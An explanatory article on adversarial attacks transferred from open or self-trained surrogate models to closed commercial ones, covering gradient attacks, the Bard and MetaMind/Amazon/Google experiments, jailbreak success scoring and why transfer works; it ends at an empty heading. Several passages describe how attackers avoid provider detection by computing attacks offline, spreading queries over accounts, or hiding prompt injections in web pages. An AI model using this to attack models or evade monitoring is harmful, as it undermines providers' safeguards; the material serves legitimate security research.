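# Adversarial attacks made on open models and transferred to closed ones

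## What a transferred attack is

A transferred attack is an attempt to make an AI model fail with an input developed on a different model. The attacker finds an input that causes errors in a model they can inspect, then gives the same input to a model whose insides they cannot see. Researchers first noticed in 2013, with image classifiers, that this can work. It has since become a practical concern for commercial chatbots, because several companies keep their strongest models on their own servers while other developers publish models that anyone can download. Inputs that make a downloaded model fail sometimes also work on a private one, probably in part because models trained on similar data develop similar weaknesses.

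In an early test on a commercial assistant, *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* (2023), Dong, Chen and colleagues altered 100 pictures from a public research set without any contact with Google's systems. They used three downloadable image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers that summarises its content, and changed each picture's pixels to move its summary as far as possible from the original's. No colour value moved by more than 16 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which is hard to notice by eye. They then uploaded the pictures to Bard, the Google chatbot that later became Gemini, and asked it to describe them. Bard got the main object wrong in 22 of the 100, describing a panda's face as a woman's and a stone castle as two men. It made no such mistake on the unaltered pictures.

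### Weights, access and the vocabulary of attacks

A neural network computes its output from an input through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its *weights*, or parameters, and training adjusts them until the outputs are good. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and see every intermediate result. A *closed* model stays on its developer's servers, and customers send it text or pictures through a website or programming interface and get answers back.

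*White-box access* to a model means holding its weights, and *black-box access* means only being able to send inputs and read outputs. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), uses "white-box" more strictly, for an attacker who knows everything about a system, including its training data. It calls an attacker who has the parameters but not the data "gray-box". By that definition most work with open-weight models is gray-box, since their developers seldom publish the training data, but research on transfer generally counts having the weights as white-box access. "Black-box" is used even more loosely. One "black-box" attacker may send a service thousands of test inputs while another sends none, and Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, urged papers to state how much access they allow.

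The *surrogate* is the model on which the attacker computes the attack, and the *target* is the model they want to affect. In the Bard test, the three encoders were surrogates and Bard was the target. Some authors call the surrogate the "source" or "substitute" and the target the "victim".

An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Goodfellow, who coined the term, argues that the input need not succeed, because otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition. Researchers studying transfer need this looser definition because they must also count inputs that work on the surrogate but fail on the target. The *perturbation budget*, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to the original. For images, it is usually a cap on how far any single colour value may move, such as 16/255 in the Bard test.

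An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a *targeted* attack must produce one particular wrong answer. ("Targeted" refers to the answer the attacker wants, not to the target model.) In Goodfellow's example, an intruder at a door with face recognition gains nothing if the system mistakes them for a random stranger, and has to pass for someone allowed to enter. A *universal* attack is one alteration that works on many different inputs. A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse.

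### The one-step gradient attack

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, published the simplest recipe for altering a picture, which they named the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

In this formula, x is the original picture, written as a list of colour values, and x′ is the altered one. L is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is and that training reduces. ∇L is the *gradient* of the loss with respect to the picture, a list showing how fast the loss would rise if each colour value went up slightly. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, +1 or −1. Multiplying by ε then moves every value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. If a pixel has a red value of 120 and the budget is 16, the new value is 136 where the gradient is positive and 104 where it is negative.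 *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) points out that a higher loss makes a wrong answer more likely but does not guarantee one. The attacker also clips any value that falls outside the permitted range, so that the result is still a valid picture.

Changes this small can matter because there are so many of them. Suppose a model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. Moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the total by ε·m·n, where n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight. The increase grows with n even if ε stays fixed, so for a picture with a hundred thousand values it can be large even when no single change is visible. Real networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply. In their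 best-known demonstration, an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, changed a classifier's label for a photograph from panda to gibbon.

A targeted version measures the loss against the label the attacker wants and subtracts the step to lower it. Many later methods take a series of small steps, recompute the gradient after each, and pull the result back inside the budget. That makes the attack stronger on the surrogate but not necessarily on other models. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran one-step and repeated attacks on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The one-step attack succeeded on ResNet-50 for 49.2% of pictures and the repeated attack for 99.6%. On VGG-16, a classifier of a different design, the one-step attack did better, succeeding for 54.6% of pictures compared with 36.5%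 for the repeated attack. Text needs a different procedure because a word can't be changed by a fraction. GCG, a 2023 method, uses the gradient to identify pieces of text that may be worth swapping.

Computing ∇L requires the model's weights. The standard algorithm, backpropagation, starts from the error at the output and works back to the input layer by layer, using each layer's weights. A closed service exposes neither the weights nor these calculations. An outsider could in principle estimate the gradient by changing one input value at a time and recording how the output shifts, but a 224-by-224-pixel image has 150,528 colour values, and a chatbot returns text, from which the loss is hard to measure. Attacks that query the target use more efficient methods, but they still have to call it many times.

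An attacker doesn't need a model's weights to submit an adversarial input x′ to it. The input is an ordinary image file or, for a language model, an ordinary string of text, so any service that accepts such files or text will accept it. Withholding a closed model's weights therefore prevents an attacker from computing an attack on that model directly, but not from submitting one computed on another model.

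### The stages, and what the provider can observe

An attacker first obtains a surrogate model. They can download an open-weight model or train their own on public data, and neither leaves a trace with the company that runs the target. Goodfellow notes that an attacker who trains their own model this way depends somewhat on luck for the results to transfer. The attacker can also send the target many inputs and train a model to imitate its answers. This tends to give a closer surrogate, but the queries appear in the provider's logs before any attack exists.

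The attacker then computes the adversarial examples on their own hardware. In the strict form of the threat model, which *Defense That Attacks* (2025) adopts, the attacker sends no queries to the target during this stage, so rate limits, account bans and monitoring cannot detect or stop the work, however long it takes. The attacker can also discard any examples that fail on the surrogate without the provider learning of them.

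The provider can first notice an attack when the altered input arrives and can be inspected. In a test by Dong and colleagues, Bard refused 5 of the 100 altered pictures and 1 of the unaltered ones. Microsoft's Bing Chat refused 30 of the same altered pictures, which the researchers attributed to the chatbot detecting noise in them. An attacker doesn't need an account with the provider if they hide instructions in a web page that an AI agent will read (a *prompt injection*).

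The attacker has to learn whether the attack worked, usually by reading the model's answer. The provider also has that answer and the input that produced it. If the attack fails, the attacker has to try another candidate, and repeated attempts are much more conspicuous than one. If each attempt independently had a 20% chance of success, an attacker would need five attempts on average for one success, and the provider would have a record of each. A universal attack has a related weakness, because it reuses the same string or pattern, which a provider can search for after identifying it once. How much an attacker gains from computing the attack in secret therefore depends heavily on the transfer rate.

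### How researchers score success

The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that succeed on a given model. The *transfer rate* is the attack success rate on the target model for attacks computed on a surrogate. Another common name is "fooling rate", which *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses for the percentage of images that the target misclassifies. Neither definition specifies what counts as a success or an attempt.

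An attack's success rate depends heavily on whether it must produce a particular wrong answer. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020) scored the same altered pictures both ways. When a standard attack was transferred from one image classifier to another, the second classifier mislabelled 48.6% of the pictures but gave the attacker's chosen label for only 1.4%. For open-ended answers, the success rate also depends on what counts as an error. Dong and colleagues counted an answer as wrong only if it misidentified the main object, and ignored wrong colours, counts and backgrounds. Counting those mistakes too would have given Bard a worse score.

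Jailbreak studies usually use a *judge*, often another language model, to mark each answer as compliant or not. Judges make mistakes, and Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) calculate the effect on measured success rates in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. If the true success rate is α, and the judge flags a share TPR of the real successes and a share FPR of the failures, the expected measured rate is TPR·α + FPR·(1−α). In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge's mix of false positives and false negatives differs between the two.

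The success rate also depends on which pictures are counted. If a classifier mislabels 10 of 100 ordinary pictures, an attack that changes nothing would have a 10% success rate. For this reason, *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) counts only images that the target classified correctly before the alteration, and Inkawhich and colleagues count only those that both the surrogate and the target classified correctly. Wang and colleagues divide by the whole set of adversarial examples. Studies also have to choose whether to count attacks that failed on the surrogate. Inkawhich and colleagues include them in both of their rates.

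In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher uses a surrogate to compute three altered versions of each of 100 pictures, 300 in all. On the surrogate, 120 versions from 70 pictures work. The closed target misdescribes 60 of the 300 versions, and these come from 45 pictures. It misdescribes 48 of the 120 versions that worked on the surrogate. For 42 of the 70 pictures, it misdescribes at least one version.

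| | All attacks counted | Only where the surrogate failed too |
|---|---|---|
| Each version scored separately | 60 of 300 = 20% | 48 of 120 = 40% |
| Each picture scored once, any of three versions | 45 of 100 = 45% | 42 of 70 = 60% |

All four figures are correct. The 20% is the chance that an input sent without screening works. The 40% is the chance per delivery after the attacker drops inputs that failed on the surrogate. Since screening uses up no deliveries and the provider can't see it, this is arguably the more realistic number for a single try. The 60% adds two more tries, which the provider can see, and leaves out 30 pictures for which the attacker found nothing that worked even on the surrogate, so it is not the chance of success for someone who needs one particular picture to work. Whether to count surrogate failures matters most for weak attacks. In the ResNet-50 test above,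 excluding them would halve the denominator for the one-step method and barely change it for the repeated one.

The lower row of the table uses *any-of-several* scoring, which can push even a low success rate close to 100% given enough tries. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of K tries succeeds with probability 1−(1−p)^K. With p at 20%, three tries give 49% and ten give 89%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and GCG 31% on the same open model, but the higher figure was based on 392 answers per request and the lower on one. A request that succeeds 1% of the time would succeed at least once in 392 tries with probability 98%.

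They also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, with no attack applied. An earlier study had reported that the model complied with 31% of these requests on a single try. They sampled 50 answers to each request at a high randomness setting, counted a request as broken if any answer complied, and found that 83% were broken.

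## Training a surrogate on the target's answers: early attacks on image classifiers

### Adversarial examples that worked on other networks

Researchers noticed transfer while checking whether adversarial examples were accidents of a single training run. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took pictures that a network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change to each that would produce a wrong label. They found one for every picture they tried. (Goodfellow notes that Battista Biggio and colleagues had published a gradient attack on a classifier earlier that year.) Networks trained from different random starting weights end up with different weights, so a change fitted to one network might well do nothing to another. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by giving the altered pictures to networks that had not been used in the search.

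Most of their measurements used MNIST, a set of grey pictures of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels square. They divided its 60,000 training pictures into two halves, trained a network of the same design on each half, and altered the test pictures until the first network misread all of them. The second network misread 5.9% of the altered pictures, compared with 2.1% of the unaltered ones and 2.4% of pictures with random noise of about the same strength, so the attack transferred only weakly. When they enlarged each change from an average of about 0.06 to 0.1, on a scale from 0 (darkest) to 1 (lightest), the second network's error rose to 43%, while random noise of that strength produced only 2.7%. A likely reason is that the smallest successful change takes a picture barely past the point where the first network's label switches, and the second network's label may switch a little further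 on.

Transfer was also stronger in one direction. A network with two hidden layers misclassified only 2% of the pictures altered to mislead a simple linear classifier. The linear classifier misclassified 28.9% of those altered to mislead the network, though its error rate was already 6.7% on unaltered pictures.

A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues examined whether different models make the same mistakes. They computed adversarial digits on a deep network and tested them on a classifier with no hidden layers. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, whereas random guesses among the nine wrong digits would match about 11% of the time. The figure fell to 54.3% for a less linear classifier.

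### Building a surrogate from labels alone

These experiments suggested that attackers could train their own surrogates, but in 2014 that required a labelled training set, which for many tasks means tens of thousands of examples. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, avoided collecting one by using the target's answers as labels. Their attacker knows what kind of input the target takes and what labels it can return, but not its design or training data. For each input, the attacker sees only one label, without probabilities.

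The attacker can't query the target on every possible input, because a picture with 784 pixels, each in one of 256 shades, has 256 to the power of 784 versions. Papernot and colleagues tried querying with random noise, but the surrogates learned nothing useful from the answers, probably because noise looks nothing like the pictures the target was built for.

1. The attacker collects a small set of realistic inputs, such as ten pictures of each digit.
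2. They choose a design for the surrogate that suits the task. For pictures this is usually a convolutional network, which scans an image for local patterns.
3. They send the pictures to the target and record its labels.
4. They train the surrogate on those pictures and labels.
5. They use the surrogate to make new pictures, add these to the set, and return to the third step.

The new pictures come from a formula much like the one-step attack:

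x_new = x + λ · sign(∇F_k(x))

Here x is a picture already in the set, k is the label the target gave it, F_k(x) is the surrogate's score for that label, and λ is a small step. The result is a copy of x, shifted in the direction in which the surrogate's score changes fastest. Papernot and colleagues reasoned that the surrogate needs the most examples along these directions to follow the target's output. The new picture doesn't have to change the target's label, because the attacker is looking for informative queries at this stage.

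Each round adds one new picture for every picture already in the set, doubling its size. Starting from 100 pictures, the attacker has 800 labels after three rounds and 6,400 after six. Once the surrogate is trained, the attacker can compute any number of adversarial examples on it without querying the target again.

### The MetaMind experiment

Papernot and colleagues tried the method on MetaMind, an online service that trained neural networks on data its customers uploaded. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST images, and after 36 hours the service produced a classifier that they could query but not inspect. Its accuracy was 94.97%. Since MetaMind's software chose the network's design, the researchers were in much the same position as an outside attacker.

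They trained one surrogate starting from 150 pictures in the MNIST test set, which the service had not trained on. To test whether the attack needed MNIST pictures, they trained another starting from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad. They then used each surrogate to alter the 10,000 MNIST test pictures with the one-step attack, with a perturbation budget of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale. MetaMind's classifier misread 84.24% of the pictures altered using the first surrogate and 78.72% of those altered using the second. These rates are out of all the altered pictures, including any that did not fool the surrogate, and they include the roughly 5% that the classifier would have misread anyway.

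As the budget grew, the classifier labeled most of the altered pictures 4 or 8, and at a budget of 0.25 it classified 89% of the 3s as 8s. Papernot and colleagues had not targeted a particular digit, and the result would have been little help to an attacker who needed a 3 classified as a 5.

### Decision boundaries and accuracy

Neither surrogate classified digits well. The first labelled 81.20% of unaltered test pictures correctly and the trackpad one only 67.00%, but their transfer rates differed by less than six percentage points. Papernot and colleagues explain this by distinguishing a model's accuracy from its *decision boundary*, the set of inputs at which its answer switches from one label to another. The attack depends on finding a small change that moves a picture across the target's boundary, and a surrogate can reveal such a change even if it mislabels many ordinary pictures.

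A surrogate that matches more of the target's labels does not always produce attacks that transfer better. Suppose the target divides points on a plane into two classes with a vertical line, and a surrogate's line is also vertical but a little too far to the right. The surrogate mislabels every point between the two lines, which may be a large share of them. But the shortest way across either line is horizontal, so a long enough step computed on the surrogate crosses both. Now suppose another surrogate's line is slanted. If the two classes form tight clusters far apart, it may label every point correctly, but the shortest way across its line runs at an angle, and a step of the same length may not reach the target's line.

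Papernot and colleagues found some direct support for this in the gradients. Near the centre of the picture, where the digit is, the surrogate's and the target's gradients had the same sign more often than by chance. The match improved as the surrogate trained, and surrogates with lower transfer rates had fewer matching pixels.

Their evidence that a surrogate's accuracy matters little is more mixed. They built three surrogates for a classifier of 43 kinds of German traffic sign. Attacks made on the least accurate, at 60.12%, transferred as well as or better than attacks made on the other two, both at 71.42%. They concluded that accuracy and transfer have no strong correlation, though three surrogates is a small sample. They also compared nine designs on MNIST, where attacks on the more accurate surrogates generally transferred better, with a correlation of about 0.88. Much of that correlation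 comes from the extremes. A surrogate with the same design as the target did best on both measures, and three designs without convolutional layers were the least accurate and had the lowest transfer rates, at 43% to 54%. The five in between had accuracies of 75% to 79% and transfer rates of 61% to 66%, with no clear relation between the two. So accuracy seems to be a poor guide to transfer among surrogates of similar design, while a badly chosen design lowers both accuracy and transfer.

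Approximating a model's decision boundary also takes far fewer queries than copying the model itself. Florian Tramèr and colleagues, in work that Papernot's group cites for comparison, tried to recover a network's exact weights from its answers and needed 108,200 queries for a small network with 2,225 parameters. Papernot and colleagues used 2,000 queries to train surrogates with more than 100,000 parameters. Their attack worked without any guarantee that the surrogates' parameters resembled the target's.

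### Transfer between different types of model

MetaMind's classifier and its surrogates were all neural networks. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, asked whether attacks also carry over between entirely different kinds of classifier. They compared five:

- A neural network, with several layers of processing.
- Logistic regression, which gives each label a weighted sum of the pixels and picks the highest.
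- A support vector machine, here also a linear model, which places its boundaries as far as possible from the training examples.
- A decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about individual pixels.
- A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training picture.

They first trained five models of each type on separate sets of 10,000 MNIST images and tested whether adversarial examples made on one model fooled others of the same type. They then trained one model of each type on the full training set and tested the examples across types. They also built an ensemble target that classified images by a vote of the five models. The table gives the share of adversarial examples that the target misclassified.

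| Target | Where the attack came from | Misread by the target |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Logistic regression trained on other pictures | over 94% |
| Neural network | Neural network trained on other pictures | at least 49% |
| Support vector machine | Logistic regression | 91.43% |
| Decision tree | Logistic regression | 87.42% |
| Decision tree | Lowest and highest of the five types | 47.20% to 89.29% |
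| Vote of all five models | Logistic regression, the strongest source | 44.14% |
| Neural network | Lowest and highest of the five types | 0.82% to 38.27% |

Papernot and colleagues describe transfer between model types as strong but uneven. Logistic regression was an excellent surrogate for the other linear model and for the decision tree, but no type produced examples that fooled the neural network more than 38.27% of the time. The nearest-neighbour classifier also resisted attacks from other types fairly well. An attacker whose surrogate differed greatly from the target could therefore fail almost completely, even on a task as easy as reading digits.

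Some of the low figures may reflect weaker attacks. The researchers tried to make every attack change the images by a similar total amount, about 11.5% on average, but their method for decision trees alters only a few pixels and averaged just 1.05%. Images altered to fool a tree were therefore less likely to mislead other models. The rows for models of the same type are not directly comparable with the others either, because they come from models with less training data and attacks with a somewhat larger budget.

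The types of both models also affected how well the surrogate learned from the target's labels. After ten rounds of the procedure, neural-network surrogates gave the same label as the target on about 77% to 83% of test digits for every type of target except the decision tree, for which they agreed on 48%. Support vector machines made poor surrogates unless the target was also a support vector machine. They matched about 12% of the labels from a neural network or logistic regression, barely above the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits.

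### The Amazon and Google services

In the same paper, Papernot and colleagues attacked models on two larger commercial platforms, Amazon Machine Learning and the Google Cloud Prediction API, which trained classifiers automatically on customers' data. The researchers uploaded the MNIST training set to each, and both produced classifiers with about 92% accuracy. Amazon's service also returned confidence values, which the researchers ignored so that the attack would rely on labels alone.

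The attacks trained surrogates starting from 100 MNIST test pictures, then altered the 10,000 test pictures with a perturbation budget of 0.3. The measure of success was the share of altered pictures that each service misclassified. The 2,000-query version capped the number of new pictures in later rounds and periodically reversed the direction of the step that created them.

| Surrogate | Queries | Misread by Amazon's model | Misread by Google's model |
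|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 800 | 96.19% | 88.94% |
| Neural network | 800 | 87.44% | 84.50% |
| Logistic regression | 2,000 | 95.83% | 97.72% |
| Neural network | 2,000 | 95.68% | 91.57% |
| Logistic regression | 6,400 | 96.43% | 92.05% |
| Neural network | 6,400 | 96.78% | 97.17% |

With 800 queries, the simpler surrogate, logistic regression, did better against both services. The Amazon result is easy to explain because the researchers later found that the service's documentation said it used logistic regression. The surrogate was therefore the same type of model as the target, a pairing that had given over 94% in the earlier comparison. A logistic regression model for MNIST has only 7,850 parameters, so the 800 labels had relatively few values to determine. Google never disclosed its method. More queries helped the neural-network surrogates most, and with 6,400 they matched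 or outperformed logistic regression.

### Defences that hid the gradient

Several defences of the time worked, often unintentionally, by making a model's gradients useless to an attacker without moving its decision boundary much. This is called *gradient masking*. An attacker can get around it by taking gradients from a surrogate instead.

Papernot and colleagues demonstrated this with *adversarial training*, in which developers include adversarial examples in the training data. They trained a digit classifier on examples with a budget of 0.15 and attacked it with a budget of 0.3. The classifier misread 10.12% of the pictures when they computed the one-step attack on the classifier itself, and 38.54% when they computed it on a surrogate. The direct attack did worse because it relied on a gradient that the training had distorted. Having the weights isn't really a disadvantage, since anyone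 who has them can also train a surrogate. Goodfellow and colleagues had found a smaller gap in 2014, when their adversarially trained network misread 17.9% of examples computed on itself and 19.6% of examples computed on an ordinary network.

*Defensive distillation*, which trains a network on the output probabilities of an earlier one, also blocked the one-step attack when the researchers computed it on the protected model, but the attack through a surrogate still worked. Adversarial training did better when it used larger changes. The surrogate attack misled a classifier trained with a budget of 0.3 on only 1.31% of pictures at that budget, and on 10.30% when the attacker's budget was 0.4. Google's service did not allow adversarial training at every step, so Papernot and colleagues added adversarial pictures to the data they uploaded and had the service train a new model. Attacks from a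 new surrogate succeeded on 94.2% of pictures after three rounds of queries and on all of them after six.

Papernot and colleagues argued that withholding the directions in which a model is sensitive gives limited protection, because an attacker can find them in other ways. Keeping a model's weights private has a similar effect.

### How far the early results reach

The success rates in these experiments are high partly because the tasks were easy to attack. MNIST has ten labels and tiny pictures, and the budget of 0.3 let each pixel change by about 76 of the 255 steps between black and white, nearly five times the limit in the Bard test. A digit stays legible under that much change because its pixels are mostly either ink or blank paper. The results also depended heavily on the budget. When Papernot and colleagues attacked a target they had trained themselves, the transfer rate was 85.22%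 at a budget of 0.5 and 22.35% at 0.25.

The researchers also knew more about their targets than many real attackers would. They had supplied the training data for all three commercial models through their own accounts, and most of their surrogates started from pictures in the same public collection. The trackpad experiment suggests that this overlap was not essential for digits, but it doesn't show how well the method would work against a company's existing product, trained on private data for a task the attacker only partly understands. The researchers told MetaMind, Amazon and Google about the attacks and noted that they had harmed no one else's models.

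The number of queries also limits the attack. For the traffic signs, which were 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures, two of the three surrogates started from 1,000 pictures instead of 100 or 150. Six rounds of doubling bring that to 64,000 labels, more than the 35,000 pictures the researchers had trained the target on. The transfer rate was 64% to 69%, still lower than for MetaMind's digits. Capping the new pictures in each round would reduce the number of queries, and Papernot and colleagues thought an attacker could hide the traffic by spreading it over many accounts. They also expected larger inputs and more complex models to require more queries.

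All of these attacks were untargeted. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey, cites a later large-scale study in which targeted examples did not transfer between different network designs. In his 2018 lecture, Goodfellow, a co-author of both 2016 papers, described the contest over small changes to pictures as a "toy game". He considered it valuable for basic research because it is clear and difficult, but said it did not represent a current problem in applied security.

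## Why an attack made on one model works on another

### Two linear models

Transfer is easiest to follow with two linear classifiers. Each one gives a picture a score, the weighted sum of its values, and answers "cat" if the score is above zero and "dog" if it is below. Call the surrogate's weights w and the target's w′. An attacker who wants the models to mistake a cat for a dog has to lower the score, and the most efficient way to lower the surrogate's score is to move the picture directly against w. If the change has length ε, the target's score falls by

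ε · |w′| · cos θ

Here ε limits the total length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), not the change to any single value. The length of the target's weights, |w′|, is measured the same way, and θ is the angle between w and w′. Its cosine is 1 if w and w′ point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. If the cosine is negative, the attack raises the target's score and makes its answer of "cat" harder to change.

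Suppose ε is 2, |w′| is 1, and the target gives the picture a score of 0.5, so its margin is 0.5. The attack lowers the score by 2·cos θ, so it transfers if cos θ exceeds 0.25, which allows an angle of up to about 75 degrees. The two models can differ a great deal, but they can't be unrelated. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and in 784 dimensions a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√784, or 0.036, with any given set of weights. Random noise of length 2 would therefore move the score by only about 0.07.

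An attacker with the target's weights could lower the score by 2, four times as much as necessary, so a change made on a poorly matched surrogate can still lower it enough. The smallest successful changes in Szegedy and colleagues' digit experiment had no such surplus. If the surrogate also has weights of length 1 and a score of 0.5, a change that barely fools it lowers the target's score by about 0.5·cos θ, which is enough only if the two sets of weights are almost parallel.

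### The size and direction of gradients

For a small enough change to its input, a neural network behaves almost like a linear model whose weights are the gradient of its loss. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, used this approximation to extend the formula to attacks on other models. The target's loss rises by about ε times the length of the target's gradient times the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. The length of the target's gradient depends only on the target and limits what even an attacker with its weights could achieve. The cosine is the fraction of that maximum that an attack made on the surrogate achieves.

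Another possible factor is how much the surrogate model's loss at a given point changes when someone retrains it on a different sample of similar data. If it changes a lot, the attack may have found a weak spot specific to one training set, which the target is unlikely to share.

Demontis and colleagues trained surrogates and targets to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, using separate sets of 5,900 pictures and no queries to the target. They built a simple and a complex version of six types of classifier, mostly by varying how heavily training penalised large weights. The simple versions had smaller gradients and resisted direct attacks better than complex versions of the same type. They were also better surrogates on average, which the researchers attribute to their smoother, more stable loss. Surrogates trained on only a fifth of the pictures did about as well. Transferred attacks came closer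 to matching direct ones when the surrogate's gradients aligned better with the target's.

The main results also held for a very different task, detecting Android malware from 5,000 yes-or-no features, where the attack could only add features so that the malware would still work. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, were an exception. They were easy to fool on digits. For example, one tree switched its answer if a certain pixel was above 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Random forests were much harder to fool on malware because the attack changed at most 30 features, and most trees probably didn't depend on any of them.

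These measurements have limited use against a closed model. Computing the alignment requires the target's gradient, which an outsider doesn't have, and gradient sizes are comparable only between models of the same type. The digit classifier with the largest gradients, a logistic regression model, was not the most vulnerable.

The formula also doesn't explain why separately trained models should have similar gradients. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested in 2014 that neural networks trained by the usual methods all resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce. They found that adversarial examples filled a continuous stretch along the direction of the one-step attack, not scattered pockets, so a target that responded to roughly the same direction would probably err too. This hypothesis would also explain why models often agree on the wrong digit. Even the less linear classifier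 in their comparison predicted the linear one's answer 53.6% of the time. They acknowledged that shared linear behaviour did not explain every mistake the models had in common. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) reported that the linear explanation was generally accepted by then, and offered a rival one.

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) compared the gradients of several large image classifiers and found them almost perpendicular for most images, although untargeted attacks transferred between the networks. Even a cosine that rounds to zero may be large enough for an attack to transfer. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.003. A cosine of 0.02 would be several times that, and would be enough if a direct attack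 on the second model could raise its loss by more than 50 times the amount needed to change its answer.

A gradient also describes a model's behaviour only very close to the original picture. When Liu and colleagues plotted the label each network gave further from the original picture, the boundaries around the correct label lined up well, but beyond them the networks gave different labels, even when they were all ResNets. An untargeted attack, which only has to cause a wrong label, can therefore transfer where a targeted attack, which has to cause a particular wrong label, fails. This fits the wide gap Inkawhich and colleagues measured between the success of the two kinds of attack.

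### How many directions models share

A surrogate needs to share only one successful direction with the target, and each model may have many. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) estimated how many in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. In the linear example, any change of length 2 fools a model if its cosine with the ideal direction is above 0.25. To count independent changes, they looked for directions that are all perpendicular to each other. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared cosines between one fixed direction and a set of perpendicular ones add up to at most 1, so at most 1/α² of them can have a cosine of at least α. For α = 0.25, that is at most 16 directions.

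One experiment used two fully connected networks, in which every unit takes input from the whole previous layer, trained on MNIST digits. With changes of length up to 5, an average of 44.28 perpendicular directions per picture fooled the surrogate, and 24.87 of these also fooled the target. For the most vulnerable pictures, more than 200 directions fooled the surrogate. Random mixtures of the successful directions fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89%. The more dimensions a model's region of successful attacks has, the more likely it is to overlap with another model's.

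Convolutional networks gave much lower numbers. The surrogate had 15.18 directions on average, of which only 2.24 transferred, although random mixtures still fooled the target 63% of the time. Later work has tended to repeat the larger figure. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) cites a space of about 25 dimensions to argue that testers may never be able to cover every attack that could transfer. That conclusion could well be right, but the 25-dimension figure comes from small networks that classify digits, with a budget about three times the average distance at which an attack first fooled the surrogate.

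Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far apart the models' boundaries lie. They moved each test picture in a straight line until one model changed its answer, did the same with another model, and compared the distances. The lines ran towards the nearest picture of another class, in an adversarial direction, or towards a random input. In most cases the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the picture to either. For a logistic regression model, the boundary in the direction of another digit was at a distance of about 4, and the other models' boundaries were within 1 of it. So an attack that goes a little further than necessary on the surrogate will probably cross the target's boundary as well. The main exception was the support vector machine, whose adversarial directions led to much larger gaps.

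The same measurements help explain why the early form of adversarial training did so little against attacks made on surrogates. In an adversarial direction, the average gap between an ordinary network's boundary and the target's was 0.32 when the target was undefended and 0.63 when it had adversarial training. The ordinary network's boundary was 1.64 away, so adding the 0.63 gap puts the defended target's boundary about 2.27 away, well within the attack budget of 5.

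### When attacks fail to transfer

Attacks do not always transfer between two accurate models, even if both are vulnerable to direct attack. Tramèr and colleagues found conditions under which something close to guaranteed transfer holds, and then built a case in which it fails. If transfer were always guaranteed, a developer could stop transferred attacks only by making the model robust to attackers with the weights as well.

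One supporting experiment used no surrogate to attack classifiers that tell 3s from 7s. It moved each digit a distance of 4 towards the other class, along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. People could still easily recognize the digits, though some pictures showed a faint "ghost" of the other digit.

| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
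| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

The direction came entirely from the data, and all four models were sensitive to it. The researchers proved that any accurate linear or quadratic classifier for this task is vulnerable to the shift. The proof doesn't cover the convolutional network, which was also the least affected. On the malware task, a similar shift that changed fewer than 10 of 1,000 features on average cut a linear model's accuracy to 65% and a neural network's to 72%.

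They then altered the digit task so that the linear and quadratic models would rely on different evidence. They gave two pixels at the centre of each image opposite signs if the digit was a 3 and the same sign if it was a 7. Neither pixel alone indicates the digit, so a linear model can't use them. A quadratic model can multiply them, and the sign of the product always identifies the digit. Before the alteration, more than 60% of one-step attacks transferred between the two models. Afterwards, ordinary gradient attacks still fooled the linear model, and changing the signs of the centre pixels fooled the quadratic one, but neither attack worked on the other model. An attacker had to combine the two changes to fool both.

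The researchers inserted this artefact on purpose and left open whether any real dataset has a similar effect. But the experiment shows that attacks don't transfer just because models are vulnerable, and that the models also have to rely on the same patterns.

### Predictive but fragile patterns

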